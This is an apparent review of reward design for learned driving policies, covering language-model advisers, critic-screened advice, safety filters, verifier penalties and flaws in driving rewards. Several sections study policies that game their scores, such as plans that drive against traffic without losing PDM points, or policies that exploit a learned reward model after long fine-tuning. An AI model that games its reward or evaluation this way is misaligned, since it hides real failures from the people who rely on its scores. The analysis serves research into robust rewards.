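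Adding a comfort reward does not always reduce progress. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a driving policy that chooses from a fixed list of paths and learns from rule-based scores. With safety rewards alone, its progress score was 63.3 out of 100. Adding a progress reward raised this to 83.8, and adding a comfort reward as well left it nearly unchanged at 84.1. The collision-avoidance score fell from 98.4 to 97.8. However, the policy learned from scores for short planned paths in recorded scenes, so it could not have learned to collect comfort rewards by standing still for a whole drive.

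Designers of driving rewards who use a gate would have to choose its anchor carefully, because a parked car would satisfy an anchor based on safety alone and also earn the comfort credit. The anchor would need to be something like a merge completed without a crash. Jaeger's CARLA reward, which gives credit only for route progress, already works much like this.

Reverse KL could select the wrong anchor here. Suppose the starting policy waits 75% of the time and merges the other 25%. A copy trained on comfort until it always waits has a divergence from the starting policy of −log 0.75, or 0.29, while a copy trained to always merge has a divergence of −log 0.25, or 1.39. The method would make comfort the anchor because its divergence is lower, so it would be safer for the designers to choose the anchor themselves.

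A constraint may suit driving better than a gate when several objectives matter. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with Lagrange multipliers that limit how often a policy breaks a rule. The paper shows that adding reward and cost before standardising distorts the multipliers. Suppose one of eight simulated merges breaks a rule, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the reward has a standard deviation of 2. If the two are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 0.5, the effective weights are about 0.99 for the reward and 0.16 for the cost.

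Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the two separately, as *SafeDojo* does. They report that policies stayed within their limits better and performed the task at least as well in a grid game, on maths problems and on a benchmark based on real-world driving. Their multipliers limit unwanted behaviour, whereas the Lagrangian rule that failed in the maths tests required more of the easy extra reward.

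## How can a driving policy use outside advice without depending on it?

Designers who write a driving reward by hand have to foresee how a policy might exploit it. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about traffic, so its advice could cover situations the designers never considered. But if they put that advice directly into the reward, the policy also learns the model's mistakes.

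Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, trained a simulated highway car on a reward that was half the simulator's own and half a language model's score. After each action, the language model received the car's speed and its time to collision in the current lane, then scored the action from 0 to 10. With the simulator's reward alone, the car completed 73% of merging episodes without a collision, at an average of about 27 metres per second. With scores from Gemma3-12B added, it completed 98% but averaged only about 23, although the prompt specified about 30 whenever that was safe. Gemma also drove slowly when it controlled the car directly, so the trained policy seems to have picked up its bias. Driving slowly also helped the car avoid collisions without driving more skilfully, because the other cars pulled ahead and left fewer to hit.

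The policy trained on Qwen3-14B's scores avoided collisions in only 54% of merging episodes, but this is weaker evidence because two training runs on the same reward can apparently differ by 20 points. In another version, Anvar and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the language model's score (on a scale from 0 to 1), added the simulator's reward and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. This is algebraically the same half-and-half average as before, yet the Qwen policy avoided collisions in 74% of episodes. Gemma's policies were slow in both versions.

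### Hints instead of orders

Chen, Leng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HCRMP* that earlier systems relied too heavily on the language model. In the HCRMP system, the language model gives hints but does not write the reward, and a policy trained with PPO controls the steering, throttle and brake.

The language model starts by classifying the scene. It encodes the road situation in four numbers and the directions of the most important nearby road users in nine more. The policy receives these 13 numbers along with camera images, the road layout, the car's motion and its route.

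A policy can learn how far to trust a hint like this because the reward doesn't depend on the hint. Suppose half of all gaps are safe, a merge earns 1 in a safe gap and −2 in an unsafe one, and waiting earns 0. If the language model judges gaps correctly 90% of the time, merging when it reports a safe gap earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so the policy learns to follow the hint. If the model is right only 58% of the time, merging earns −0.26 on average, and the policy learns to wait regardless of the hint. This works only if the hints are about as reliable on the road as they were in training. A policy trained with 90% accurate hints would keep following them even if heavy rain cut their accuracy to 58%.

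The language model also sets the weights on separate critics for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency. The weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and PPO trains the policy on the weighted sum of the critics' advantages. The policy has much less protection from bad advice here. As in the earlier example of a tight merge, changing the weights can turn a discouraged action into an encouraged one, and the mistake does not show up in later rewards because the weights determine what counts as a good outcome.

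HCRMP tries to steady the weights by adding traffic rules to the language model's prompt. It searches a collection of national standards, local regulations and industry guidelines for the three passages closest in meaning to the current scene. For example, this should help the model account for the rule that a merging car has to give way. However, traffic law doesn't specify how to weigh safety against progress, so the language model still has to turn the rules into numbers. A minimum safety weight would limit the damage from poorly chosen weights more directly, but HCRMP's formula doesn't include one.

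Language models also answer too slowly for a car that adjusts its controls many times a second. HCRMP therefore stores past scenes with the weights that the language model chose for them. If a new answer doesn't arrive in time, the system uses the weights from the most similar stored scene. This lets training continue, but it can repeat an old mistake. Since the nine numbers for nearby road users record directions but not speeds, the system might match a scene with a slow lorry to one with a fast lorry.

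The critics and their weights are used only during training, but the 13 scene numbers are part of the policy's input, so the car still needs the language model, or a substitute for it, while driving.

### HCRMP's results in CARLA

Chen and colleagues tested HCRMP in Town 2 of the CARLA simulator at three traffic densities. The tests covered overtaking, merging, a hidden pedestrian and a "trilemma", presumably a scene where all three options are risky. The table shows the percentage of episodes in dense traffic completed without a major violation.

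| Scene | PPO alone | AutoReward | VLM-RL | HCRMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 62 | 70 | 50 | 87 |
| Merging | 68 | 71 | 50 | 86 |
| Hidden pedestrian | not tested | 24 | 41 | 61 |
| Trilemma | not tested | 32 | 54 | 64 |

In AutoReward, a language model writes the reward and revises it after seeing the training results. The table shows AutoReward's results after five revisions. With the first draft of the reward, AutoReward completed only 51% of dense merges, well below PPO with no language model, so the revisions mattered a lot. VLM-RL takes its reward from a vision-language model, which reads images and text.

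HCRMP's overall success rate was 80.3%, close to the average of the twelve combinations of scene and density. The rate was about 92% for overtaking and merging but about 68% for the two dangerous scenes. In dense traffic, the car still collided in 39% of hidden-pedestrian episodes and 36% of trilemmas. The paper's headline 11.4% reduction in collisions matches the gap between HCRMP and VLM-RL in the dangerous scenes, where their average collision rates were about 32% and 44%, so the reduction is in percentage points.

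VLM-RL is a weak baseline here, since plain PPO beat it in every overtaking and merging test. PPO is a better comparison, and HCRMP beat it by a large margin, 18 points, in dense merging. But HCRMP also has separate critics and richer inputs. Without a version that keeps the critics but holds their weights constant, we can't tell how much the language model's choice of weights contributed to the lead.

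It is also hard to tell whether the car became passive, because the averages reported for the dense pedestrian scene seem inconsistent. They are a speed of 9.0 metres per second, a time of 48.6 seconds and a distance of 78 metres, but a car at that speed would cover more than 400 metres in that time.

### Nobody corrupted the hints

Chen and colleagues claim that the policy can counteract the language model's errors. Their closest evidence is an ablation, a test that removes parts of the system, in the medium-density trilemma. Success was 40% without the scene hints and 48% without the module that looks up traffic rules. The ablation table omits the full system, which reached 69% in the same scene in the main results. If the conditions matched, removing the hints lowered success by 29 points and removing the rules module lowered it by 21. The ablation's only other row, 54% for a version "with"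 the scene hints, is hard to use because it is unclear which other parts that version lacked.

These figures suggest that the hints are useful, but they don't show that bad hints are harmless. A policy that does 29 points better with hints may do much worse when they are wrong. A direct test would reverse a known share of the hints, say 10%, 30% and 50%, and measure how quickly success falls as the share rises. The test would need to run both during training, when the policy can learn to discount the hints, and afterwards, when it can't. A separate test should corrupt the critic weights, because the policy has less protection against errors in them.

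*ICR-Drive* (2026) describes a similar test on two driving systems that follow written instructions. Misleading instructions lowered their driving scores by 34 and 33 points on short routes. Random noise in the wording lowered the second system's score by only half a point, so testing with noise alone could badly underestimate the danger. HCRMP's score would probably fall less, because these two systems are designed to obey their instructions.

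Chen and colleagues motivate their design, HCRMP, with a 2025 measurement that only 57.95% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's outputs on driving tasks were free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false content. The figure doesn't measure the error rate of newer models or of the particular hints that HCRMP uses.

*Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises HCRMP for struggling when traffic density shifts and for lacking tests outside CARLA. The paper proposes using the language model only before driving, to extract fixed rules and to refine the reward with a human checking the result. Delays in the model's answers then can't affect driving. People also need to inspect each rule only once, but if they miss a bad rule, it applies on every drive.

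### Advice that has to pass the critic

*Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own critics to screen advice from a vision-language model. The researchers fine-tuned this model, which has 1 billion parameters, on recordings of expert driving in CARLA. While the policy trains, the model looks at a bird's-eye view of the scene and suggests a steering, throttle and brake command. It runs in the background, so the simulator doesn't wait for it. The finished policy has only 3.8 million parameters and drives without the model.

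For each suggestion, the system calculates

A = Q(suggested action) − Q(policy's own action)

where each Q is the lower of two critics' estimates. If A is zero or negative, the policy ignores the suggestion. If A is positive, training makes the suggested action more likely, with a weight of exp(A/2) up to a maximum of 20. Suppose the adviser suggests merging and the policy would wait. If the critics give merging 3 and waiting 1, A is 2 and the weight is about 2.7. A further multiplier on all the advice normally fades during training, so that the policy relies more and more on its own experience.

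The table compares the adviser driving alone with two learning algorithms, each with and without screened advice. DrQv2 is designed to learn from images, and SAC is the algorithm described earlier. The figures are percentages of routes completed successfully, and those for the learners are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Adviser alone | DrQv2 alone | DrQv2 with advice | SAC alone | SAC with advice |
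|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 49 | 38 | 46 | 3 | 8 |
| NoCrash, training town | 68 | 66 | 54 | 4 | 30 |
| NoCrash, new town | 60 | 77 | 63 | 7 | 29 |

Advice helped when the adviser clearly drove better than DrQv2 did alone. When DrQv2 alone drove about as well as the adviser or better, advice lowered its success rate by 12 to 14 points, although it also reduced collisions with other vehicles. A reliable screen should have prevented most of that loss by rejecting the worse suggestions. This pattern is tentative because the advised DrQv2 runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 15 to 21 points.

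Outside driving, *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on visual reasoning and navigation tasks, using a vision-language model's help only when the policy was uncertain. Help was most useful when it led the policy to rewards it would otherwise have missed. Some of the trained policies ended up better than the model that had guided them. However, a policy that is confident in a bad action gets no help under this approach.

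SAC became dependent on the guidance during training. When Qu and colleagues let the guidance fade early, training became unstable and the policy collapsed, so they kept the guidance at a constant strength. The trained policy doesn't need the guidance to drive, but it received it throughout training.

Found-RL's two other methods screen the adviser's suggestions less. One trains the critics to rate the suggested action above the recorded one by a fixed margin. The other adds a bonus to the reward when an image-and-text model rates the car's action as suited to the scene. On the Leaderboard test, DrQv2 reached 60% with the first and 57% with the second, both better than with screened advice. On NoCrash, neither method improved on DrQv2 alone. Screening by the critics therefore has no clear advantage in these experiments.

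### When the critic is wrong about the advice

If the critics overrate a bad suggestion, Found-RL can make the policy imitate it strongly. In the example with A = 2, an overestimate of two points raises the weight from 2.7 to 7.4, and an overestimate of four points raises it to the maximum of 20. The formula gives the most weight to suggestions that the critics rate far above the policy's own action, and some suggestions will be rated that highly only because of a critic's error.

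The critics can also reject good advice. Taking the lower of two estimates penalises unfamiliar actions, but an adviser is most useful when it suggests actions the policy hasn't tried. The comparison is also biased towards the policy's own action, because training has steered the policy towards actions that the critics overrate.

A flaw in the reward is even harder to fix with outside advice. If the reward favours parking on the ramp over merging, a critic that predicts the reward accurately will also score parking higher. The system will then discard advice to merge, which could have exposed the flaw.

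Errors are more likely because the advice has the most influence early in training, when the critics have learned the least. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), a robotics paper, this kind of filter made all the results worse, and early mistakes by the critic were one suggested cause. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) describes a way to train the filter before the student starts. The teacher acts alone for a while, and its experience trains a value estimator. The student then begins, and the estimated values determine whether the teacher's action or the student's is used.

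A policy can also weight a demonstrated action by the probability that it is better than the policy's own, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) estimates this probability with an ensemble of critics. In the earlier example, merging had an average estimate of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and waiting had 0.5 with 0.1. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, there is about a 73% chance that merging is better, so the demonstration would get a weight of 0.73 instead of 1. This reduces the effect of errors that vary between critics, but not of errors they share.

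The weight on advice can also be learned from measured results instead of a critic's predictions. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) applies this to a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. A weight of 1 leaves the model unchanged, a lower weight reduces the influence of the written reasoning, and a higher one increases it. The weight can change at every step. The model drove better with learned weights than with fixed ones, including in closed-loop tests. The advice here comes from the model itself, but the approach could work for an outside adviser if engineers can replay a scene with different weights and compare the outcomes.

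### Corrections that fade as the car improves

A different kind of advice comes from a safety filter, which predicts where an action will take the car over the next few moments and replaces the action if the car would come too close to an obstacle. Because the filter prevents accidents during training, it can hide the policy's mistakes.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used SAC to train three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a filter corrected unsafe actions. When they removed the filter after training, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. The critics had learned to associate unsafe proposals with safe outcomes because the filter had corrected those proposals every time. Similarly, a critic could overrate merging into a tiny gap from a motorway ramp if a filter always braked in time.

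Learning only from the actions the robots actually carried out reduced collisions to 8.0%. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so they had no experience of escaping one. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generated artificial near-collision scenes and trained the policy to copy the filter's response to them. With both changes, the three robots had no collisions in 300 test episodes. When the researchers tested the policy, without further training, on 16 robots in a space with two obstacles, 7.0% of episodes had a collision, compared with 100% when the policy was trained without the artificial scenes.

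SOAR-Flow, Li and colleagues' driving system with gradually calibrated critics, also trains its critics on the actions the car carried out. Whenever the filter corrects an action, the policy learns to choose one closer to the correction. A separate predictor network estimates how much the filter will intervene in the future, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (at every step). The policy learns from this estimate to prefer actions that need less intervention later, such as slowing down before a bend.

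The predictor also controls how strongly these two lessons affect the policy. After each round, their weight λ changes to

λ + η(P − κλ)

where P is the average predicted intervention, smoothed over recent rounds, and η and κ are constants. The system also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. Suppose η is 1 and κ is 0.1. If P stays at 0.04, λ settles at 0.4. If the car improves and P drops to 0.01, λ falls to about 0.2 after ten rounds and eventually settles at 0.1. The filter itself stays on at full strength throughout training, and only its influence on what the policy learns fades.

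In the MetaDrive simulator, the filter corrected 0.72% of the trained policy's actions, compared with 1.98% without the predictor and 4.98% without learning from the corrected actions. Li and colleagues also tested the policy with the filter switched off, which is the right test given the robots' 98.3% result. The full system's rate of safe completion was 100%, compared with 91.6% without the predictor and 86.4% without learning from corrections. Taking out the predictor removes both the warning about future interventions and the signal for fading, so these results don't show how much the fading contributed.

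On the real unmanned vehicle, the correction rate was 0.68%, compared with 4.31% for a policy that only imitated a human driver. The vehicle then drove around a bend with two obstacles that had not appeared in training. With the filter off, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 18 of 20 for another reinforcement learning method and 17 of 20 for a fixed controller.

If the predictor underestimates future interventions, λ falls too soon and the policy stops learning from corrections it still needs. Training tends to fix this mistake, because the filter keeps intervening and the predictor learns from the recorded interventions that its estimate was too low. If the predictor overestimates, the policy keeps copying the filter for longer than necessary. Li and colleagues prove that the guidance fades to zero, but only if predicted intervention does too. A predictor stuck at 0.02 would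 hold λ at 0.2 in the example, even if the car no longer needed any correction.

The predictor can't learn about dangers that the filter misses. If the filter underestimates the speed of an approaching lorry, it allows the merge and the system records no intervention. Predicted intervention falls, the guidance fades, and the policy seems to have become independent when it has learned to make unsafe merges that the filter allows.

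Favoring a low correction rate can also encourage timid driving, since a car that waits on the ramp rarely needs correcting. That didn't happen in Li and colleagues' tests, where the vehicle drove faster than the fixed controller. But the tests used obstacle courses rather than dense traffic, where the incentive to wait is stronger.

### A penalty for needing a second try

*CritiqueDriveVLM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, and penalizes it for using help. A second model, the verifier, scores each answer and its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of perception, logic and safety. If the answer doesn't get full marks, the verifier writes a critique and the policy tries again. The policy gets at most two tries.

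The reward for the final answer combines credit for the correct format, credit for the correct choice and a share of the verifier's marks. The system subtracts a fixed penalty if the policy needed a second try, so an answer that is right the first time earns more than one that is right only after a critique. GRPO then trains the policy on groups of four answers.

The policy chose the correct option 62.86% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.49% after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Adding the verifier's marks raised this to 67.46%, and adding the second try and its penalty raised it to 76.54%. Liu and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing over-reliance on the verifier, but they did not test the critiques without the penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

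The 76.54% may not measure an independent policy either, because Liu and colleagues describe the verifier as guiding the model while it answers. In their example from testing, the policy misses a pedestrian until a critique points out the mistake. They then trained a copy that answers without a verifier or written reasoning, which cut the average response time from 3,482 milliseconds to 416. The copy scored 68.59%, compared with 61.73% for a model that also answered directly but had only ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the eight-point drop from 76.54% probably comes from losing the written reasoning rather than the verifier.

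The verifier decides whether the policy gets a second try, so its mistakes affect the reward directly. Suppose a correct choice is worth 1, full marks from the verifier are worth 0.6 and the penalty is 0.3, leaving out the credit for format. A correct answer that the verifier approves earns 1.6. If the verifier wrongly gives that answer half marks for safety both times and the policy keeps it, the reward is 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. If the critique leads the policy to switch to a wrong answer that gets full marks, the reward is only 0.3. Because the reward includes a check against known correct answers, the policy earns more by keeping a correct answer than by following a bad critique, though it still earns more by writing in a way that the verifier scores highly.

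This protection disappears when all four answers in a group are wrong. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on the first try gets a reward of 0.6, more than any wrong answer that needed a second try, so GRPO gives it a positive advantage. The verifier was trained mostly on labels written by a much larger model, with people checking the data, and it may share that model's errors.

Liu and colleagues did not test the policy in closed-loop driving. Their method relies on the multiple-choice test's answer key, and no such key gives the right moment to merge from a ramp. Engineers who wanted to use the method for merging would need another source of correct answers, such as the outcomes of simulated merges. Otherwise, the penalty would teach the policy to satisfy the verifier sooner, including when the verifier is wrong.

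## Which driving hazards can a whole panel of scorers miss?

An extra scorer or adviser helps with a hazard only if it has information that the others lack. Suppose a car is about to merge, and its object detector misses a motorcycle riding beside a lorry in the near lane. A time-to-collision formula, a safety critic and a learned reward model all use the detector's list of vehicles, so all three score the merge as if the gap were empty. If the scorers made mistakes independently, each in 1% of merges, all three would be wrong about once in a million merges, but if detector errors cause all three to be wrong in 1% of merges, the rate is at least one in a hundred.

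Shared training data can have the same effect. When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Scorers trained on this data can't learn, for example, that a tight merge would have made the driver behind brake hard. Scorers may also all omit the same factor, such as the direction of traffic in a lane, or all lack examples of a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. The scorers then agree, and Afrin and Shihab proved that the error can't be detected from their scores alone.

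### A reward that prefers a crash to a parked car

Sometimes the reward is faulty before anyone trains a scorer on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details, and developed eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

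| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, with no assurance that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers paid for a way of driving; none of the 8 studied closely gave an assurance |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks a clearly worse drive higher | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
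| 4. Loopholes | The trained car repeatedly does something unwanted that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car drives acceptably | All 8 that described their process |
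| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The crash earned a higher total under seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate. For instance, the reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, the same amount a car earns by moving 0.02 millimetres. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway would earn about 500 points, while a parked car would earn none.

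The third check asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours not driving at all. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Assuming that crashes happen halfway, the distance driven per crash is then

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

Suppose trips are 10 km long, arriving earns 1 point, crashing loses 10 and parking earns 0. Driving and parking then score equally when p, the probability of arriving, is 10/11. That is ten successful trips for each crash, or one crash every 105 km. A car that crashed slightly less often would score better than a parked one. To make driving worthwhile only above a million kilometres per crash, the designers would have to raise the penalty to about 100,000.

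None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed 4,666 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

Large penalties can teach a car never to move, so designers have a reason to keep them small. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value as the car improves.

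The CARLA reward ranks a crash above staying parked, so an ensemble of accurate critics trained on it would too. Engineers can check a learned reward model for the same error by comparing its scores for a successful drive, a crash and a parked car.

Even a sensible reward can leave out something that matters to passengers. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A reward for the share of the route completed gives both taxis the same average, although most passengers would prefer the second. CaRL's reward is also based on route completion, so critics trained on it could not distinguish the two taxis by their progress.

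### Driving for the score

Many recent driving policies train on the score that researchers use to compare them. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, uses the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC scores the car on avoiding collisions that are its fault, DAC on staying on the road, EP on progress, TTC on time to collision and C on comfort. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

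The PDM score formula does not account for the direction of traffic in a lane. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) shifted planned paths sideways so that the car drove against the direction of traffic, without changing its speed. They compared 42 such paths with matching legal ones. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the mean difference in PDM score was only about 0.00002.

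A policy trained on the score could therefore get worse at keeping to the correct direction without losing points. Zhu and colleagues compared policies before and after reinforcement learning. They measured PDM score, direction and lane keeping for four-second plans on recorded scenes. They also ran closed-loop tests in 288 difficult scenes, where the policy made a new plan every half second.

The closed-loop tests carried out plans in two ways. In one, a tracking controller steered a simple model of the car towards the planned path, as it does when NAVSIM calculates the PDM score. In the other, called playback, the simulated car followed the plan exactly. The last two columns show the change in PDM score in these tests.

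| Policy | PDM score, before → after | Right direction | Lane keeping | Closed loop, controller | Closed loop, playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | +0.186 | +0.156 |

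After reinforcement learning, three of the four policies improved with the controller but got worse under playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 under playback. This reversal shows that part of the gain depends on how the car follows the plan, which a scorer that always assumes the same controller can't detect. The results with the controller may still be closer to real driving, since real cars also have controllers.

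Scorers that judge each plan separately can also miss a problem that appears only across successive plans. In an earlier playback test, 82.6% of Qwen-Drive's plans after reinforcement learning predicted that the car would soon slow down, but the next plan, half a second later, usually called for a higher speed. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven new plans raised the speed that the previous plan had predicted, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. Each plan could look cautious while the car kept speeding up, so adding more scorers that judge one plan at a time would not reveal the pattern. Zhu and colleagues did not establish how much this pattern contributed to the lower scores.

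NoRD improved on all of these measures, so training on the PDM score doesn't always make driving worse in other ways. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed list of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from finding strange ones.

Comfort is part of the PDM score, but the test for it is too easy to pass. Only 0.14% of Zhu and colleagues' evaluations failed it. The test uses the car's motion after the controller has smoothed the plan. When they smoothed the plans of another policy, DiffusionDrive v2, about 70% of the changes in heading disappeared, but the mean score changed by less than 0.01.

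*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports extended comfort, a measure that compares consecutive plans and is not part of the PDM score. Reinforcement learning lowered it from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 for two ReCogDrive models, and from 63.7 to 19.7 for Qwen-Drive, on a scale of 0 to 100. The ordinary PDM score rose for these policies, while an extended version that includes this measure fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points. NoRD was again the exception, and its extended comfort fell by less than two points.

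When Zhu and colleagues rescored plans from the same policies, the extended score rose slightly. Their rescoring probably left out the comparison between consecutive plans. In a separate test that included that comparison, extended comfort again fell sharply for these three policies, but their total scores hardly changed.

Human raters do not necessarily close such gaps. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the rater score for Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset. The score compares a plan with up to three paths that people have rated and uses the best match. One generous rating is therefore enough for a plan to score well, which is the opposite of worst-case optimisation (WCO). The score also checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a plan could swerve towards a cyclist at four seconds and return by five without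 losing points. For training, the paper replaces the best match with a weighted average of the ratings and checks the position every second.

### Reward models that learn from the same labels

A learned reward model can cover considerations that are hard to write as a formula, but it depends on its labels. *Gen-Drive* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) trained one on comparisons between simulated driving plans. Simple rules first rejected plans that led to a collision or left the road. If the rules didn't settle a comparison, GPT-4o looked at images of the scene and chose the better plan. *Gen-Drive* then used the reward model to fine-tune a driving policy and to pick the best of 16 plans while driving.

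The policy's closed-loop score on nuPlan peaked and then fell:

| Fine-tuning steps | Overall score | Collision score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851 | 0.937 |
| 500 | 0.844 | 0.935 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
| 1,500 | 0.846 | 0.932 |
| 2,000 | 0.812 | 0.921 |

After 2,000 steps the policy drove worse than it had before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited the reward model, and they stopped training at 1,000 steps. This resembles the curve from Gao's gold-model experiments, but the evidence is weaker because Huang and colleagues do not report whether the learned reward kept rising, and the differences may come from a single training run.

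The learned reward was still more useful than the hand-written one. A single plan had a closed-loop score of 0.826. Picking the best of 16 plans by PDM score lowered this to 0.809, while picking with the learned reward raised it to 0.851. But an ensemble trained on the same comparisons would probably share GPT-4o's mistakes.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language reward model with 1 billion parameters to score driving plans. Its training labels for safety, progress and comfort came from the rules behind the PDM score, and its legality labels came from Qwen3.5, a larger language model. DriveReward agreed with the labels 80.6% of the time on collisions, 81.2% on staying on the road and 97.6% on legality. Because the legality figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5, a mistake that both models made would count as correct. A panel of DriveReward, Qwen3.5 and the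 PDM score would be much less independent than it sounds, because DriveReward was trained on labels from Qwen3.5 and the PDM rules.

They then trained a policy on different rewards and tested it in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA.

| Training reward | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
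| PDM score predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDM score from rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus DriveReward's scores for legality and following directions | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

All three rewards improved the overall driving score but cut the comfort score by more than half. Combining the rule-based and learned scores gave the highest driving score and the lowest comfort score. The PDM score's comfort term was at its maximum for almost every plan in the training data, so neither source gave the policy much signal about comfort. This is the closest driving result to a panel whose scorers all miss the same problem, although it combines different objectives rather than several models of the same objective.

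Some systems also use the same scorer twice. *RAPiD* (2026) trains a critic on a version of the PDM score, then uses that critic both to train the driving policy and to choose among plans on the road. If the critic overrates a tight merge, training makes the policy more likely to propose it, and the same error keeps the critic from rejecting it on the road.

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary comparisons and still be unsafe to search against. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested this on simulated robots, using a planner that scores 256 candidate plans and favours high-scoring ones. In one drawer-opening test, a person's labels agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time when the person expressed a preference. A planner that searched hard using a reward model trained on these labels did not open the drawer in any of 20 runs. The planner's starting policy, which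 copied demonstrations, opened it in all 10 of its runs.

What matters is how much the reward model's errors vary between the candidate plans. If σ is the standard deviation of those errors and the planner takes the top plan of N, its true advantage over the average plan can fall short of the predicted one by up to

σ × √(N − 1).

With 256 plans, the shortfall is about 16σ in the worst case. If σ is 0.5 and the model predicts a gain of 3, the chosen plan could be worth 5 less than the average plan. According to *SAFER* (2026), a driving planner also tends to choose plans that its model overrates, typically plans missing from its data.

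Bakshi and Bose found that ensembles helped on some tasks but not others. No published driving study appears to compare one learned reward model with an ensemble under the same training. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several driving rewards, but its hand-written baselines use one reward each. Researchers could test this by repeating the *Gen-Drive* experiment with one reward model and with an ensemble of five, and measuring whether the closed-loop score still falls after 1,000 steps.

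### The pedestrian missing from the logs

Driving logs contain few serious mistakes and even fewer accidents. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) created a hazard that their logs lacked. They rebuilt recorded streets in 3D and added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision. They also made a matching version of each scene without the pedestrian.

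The plans of two existing driving models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, avoided a collision in only 26.1% and 39.0% of the test scenes. After five rounds of training on new scenes, with more examples of whatever the models still got wrong, the rates rose to 57.9% and 76.5%. The models braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the matching scenes. On a real vehicle, ReCogDrive passed safely in 4 of 5 trials, up from 1 of 5, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

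The matching scenes were essential to training. Without them, the collision-free rate reached 94.4%, but only because the car braked indiscriminately. A panel that measured only collisions would have ranked this car higher. The successful models slowed down before reaching the parked vehicle but still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared.

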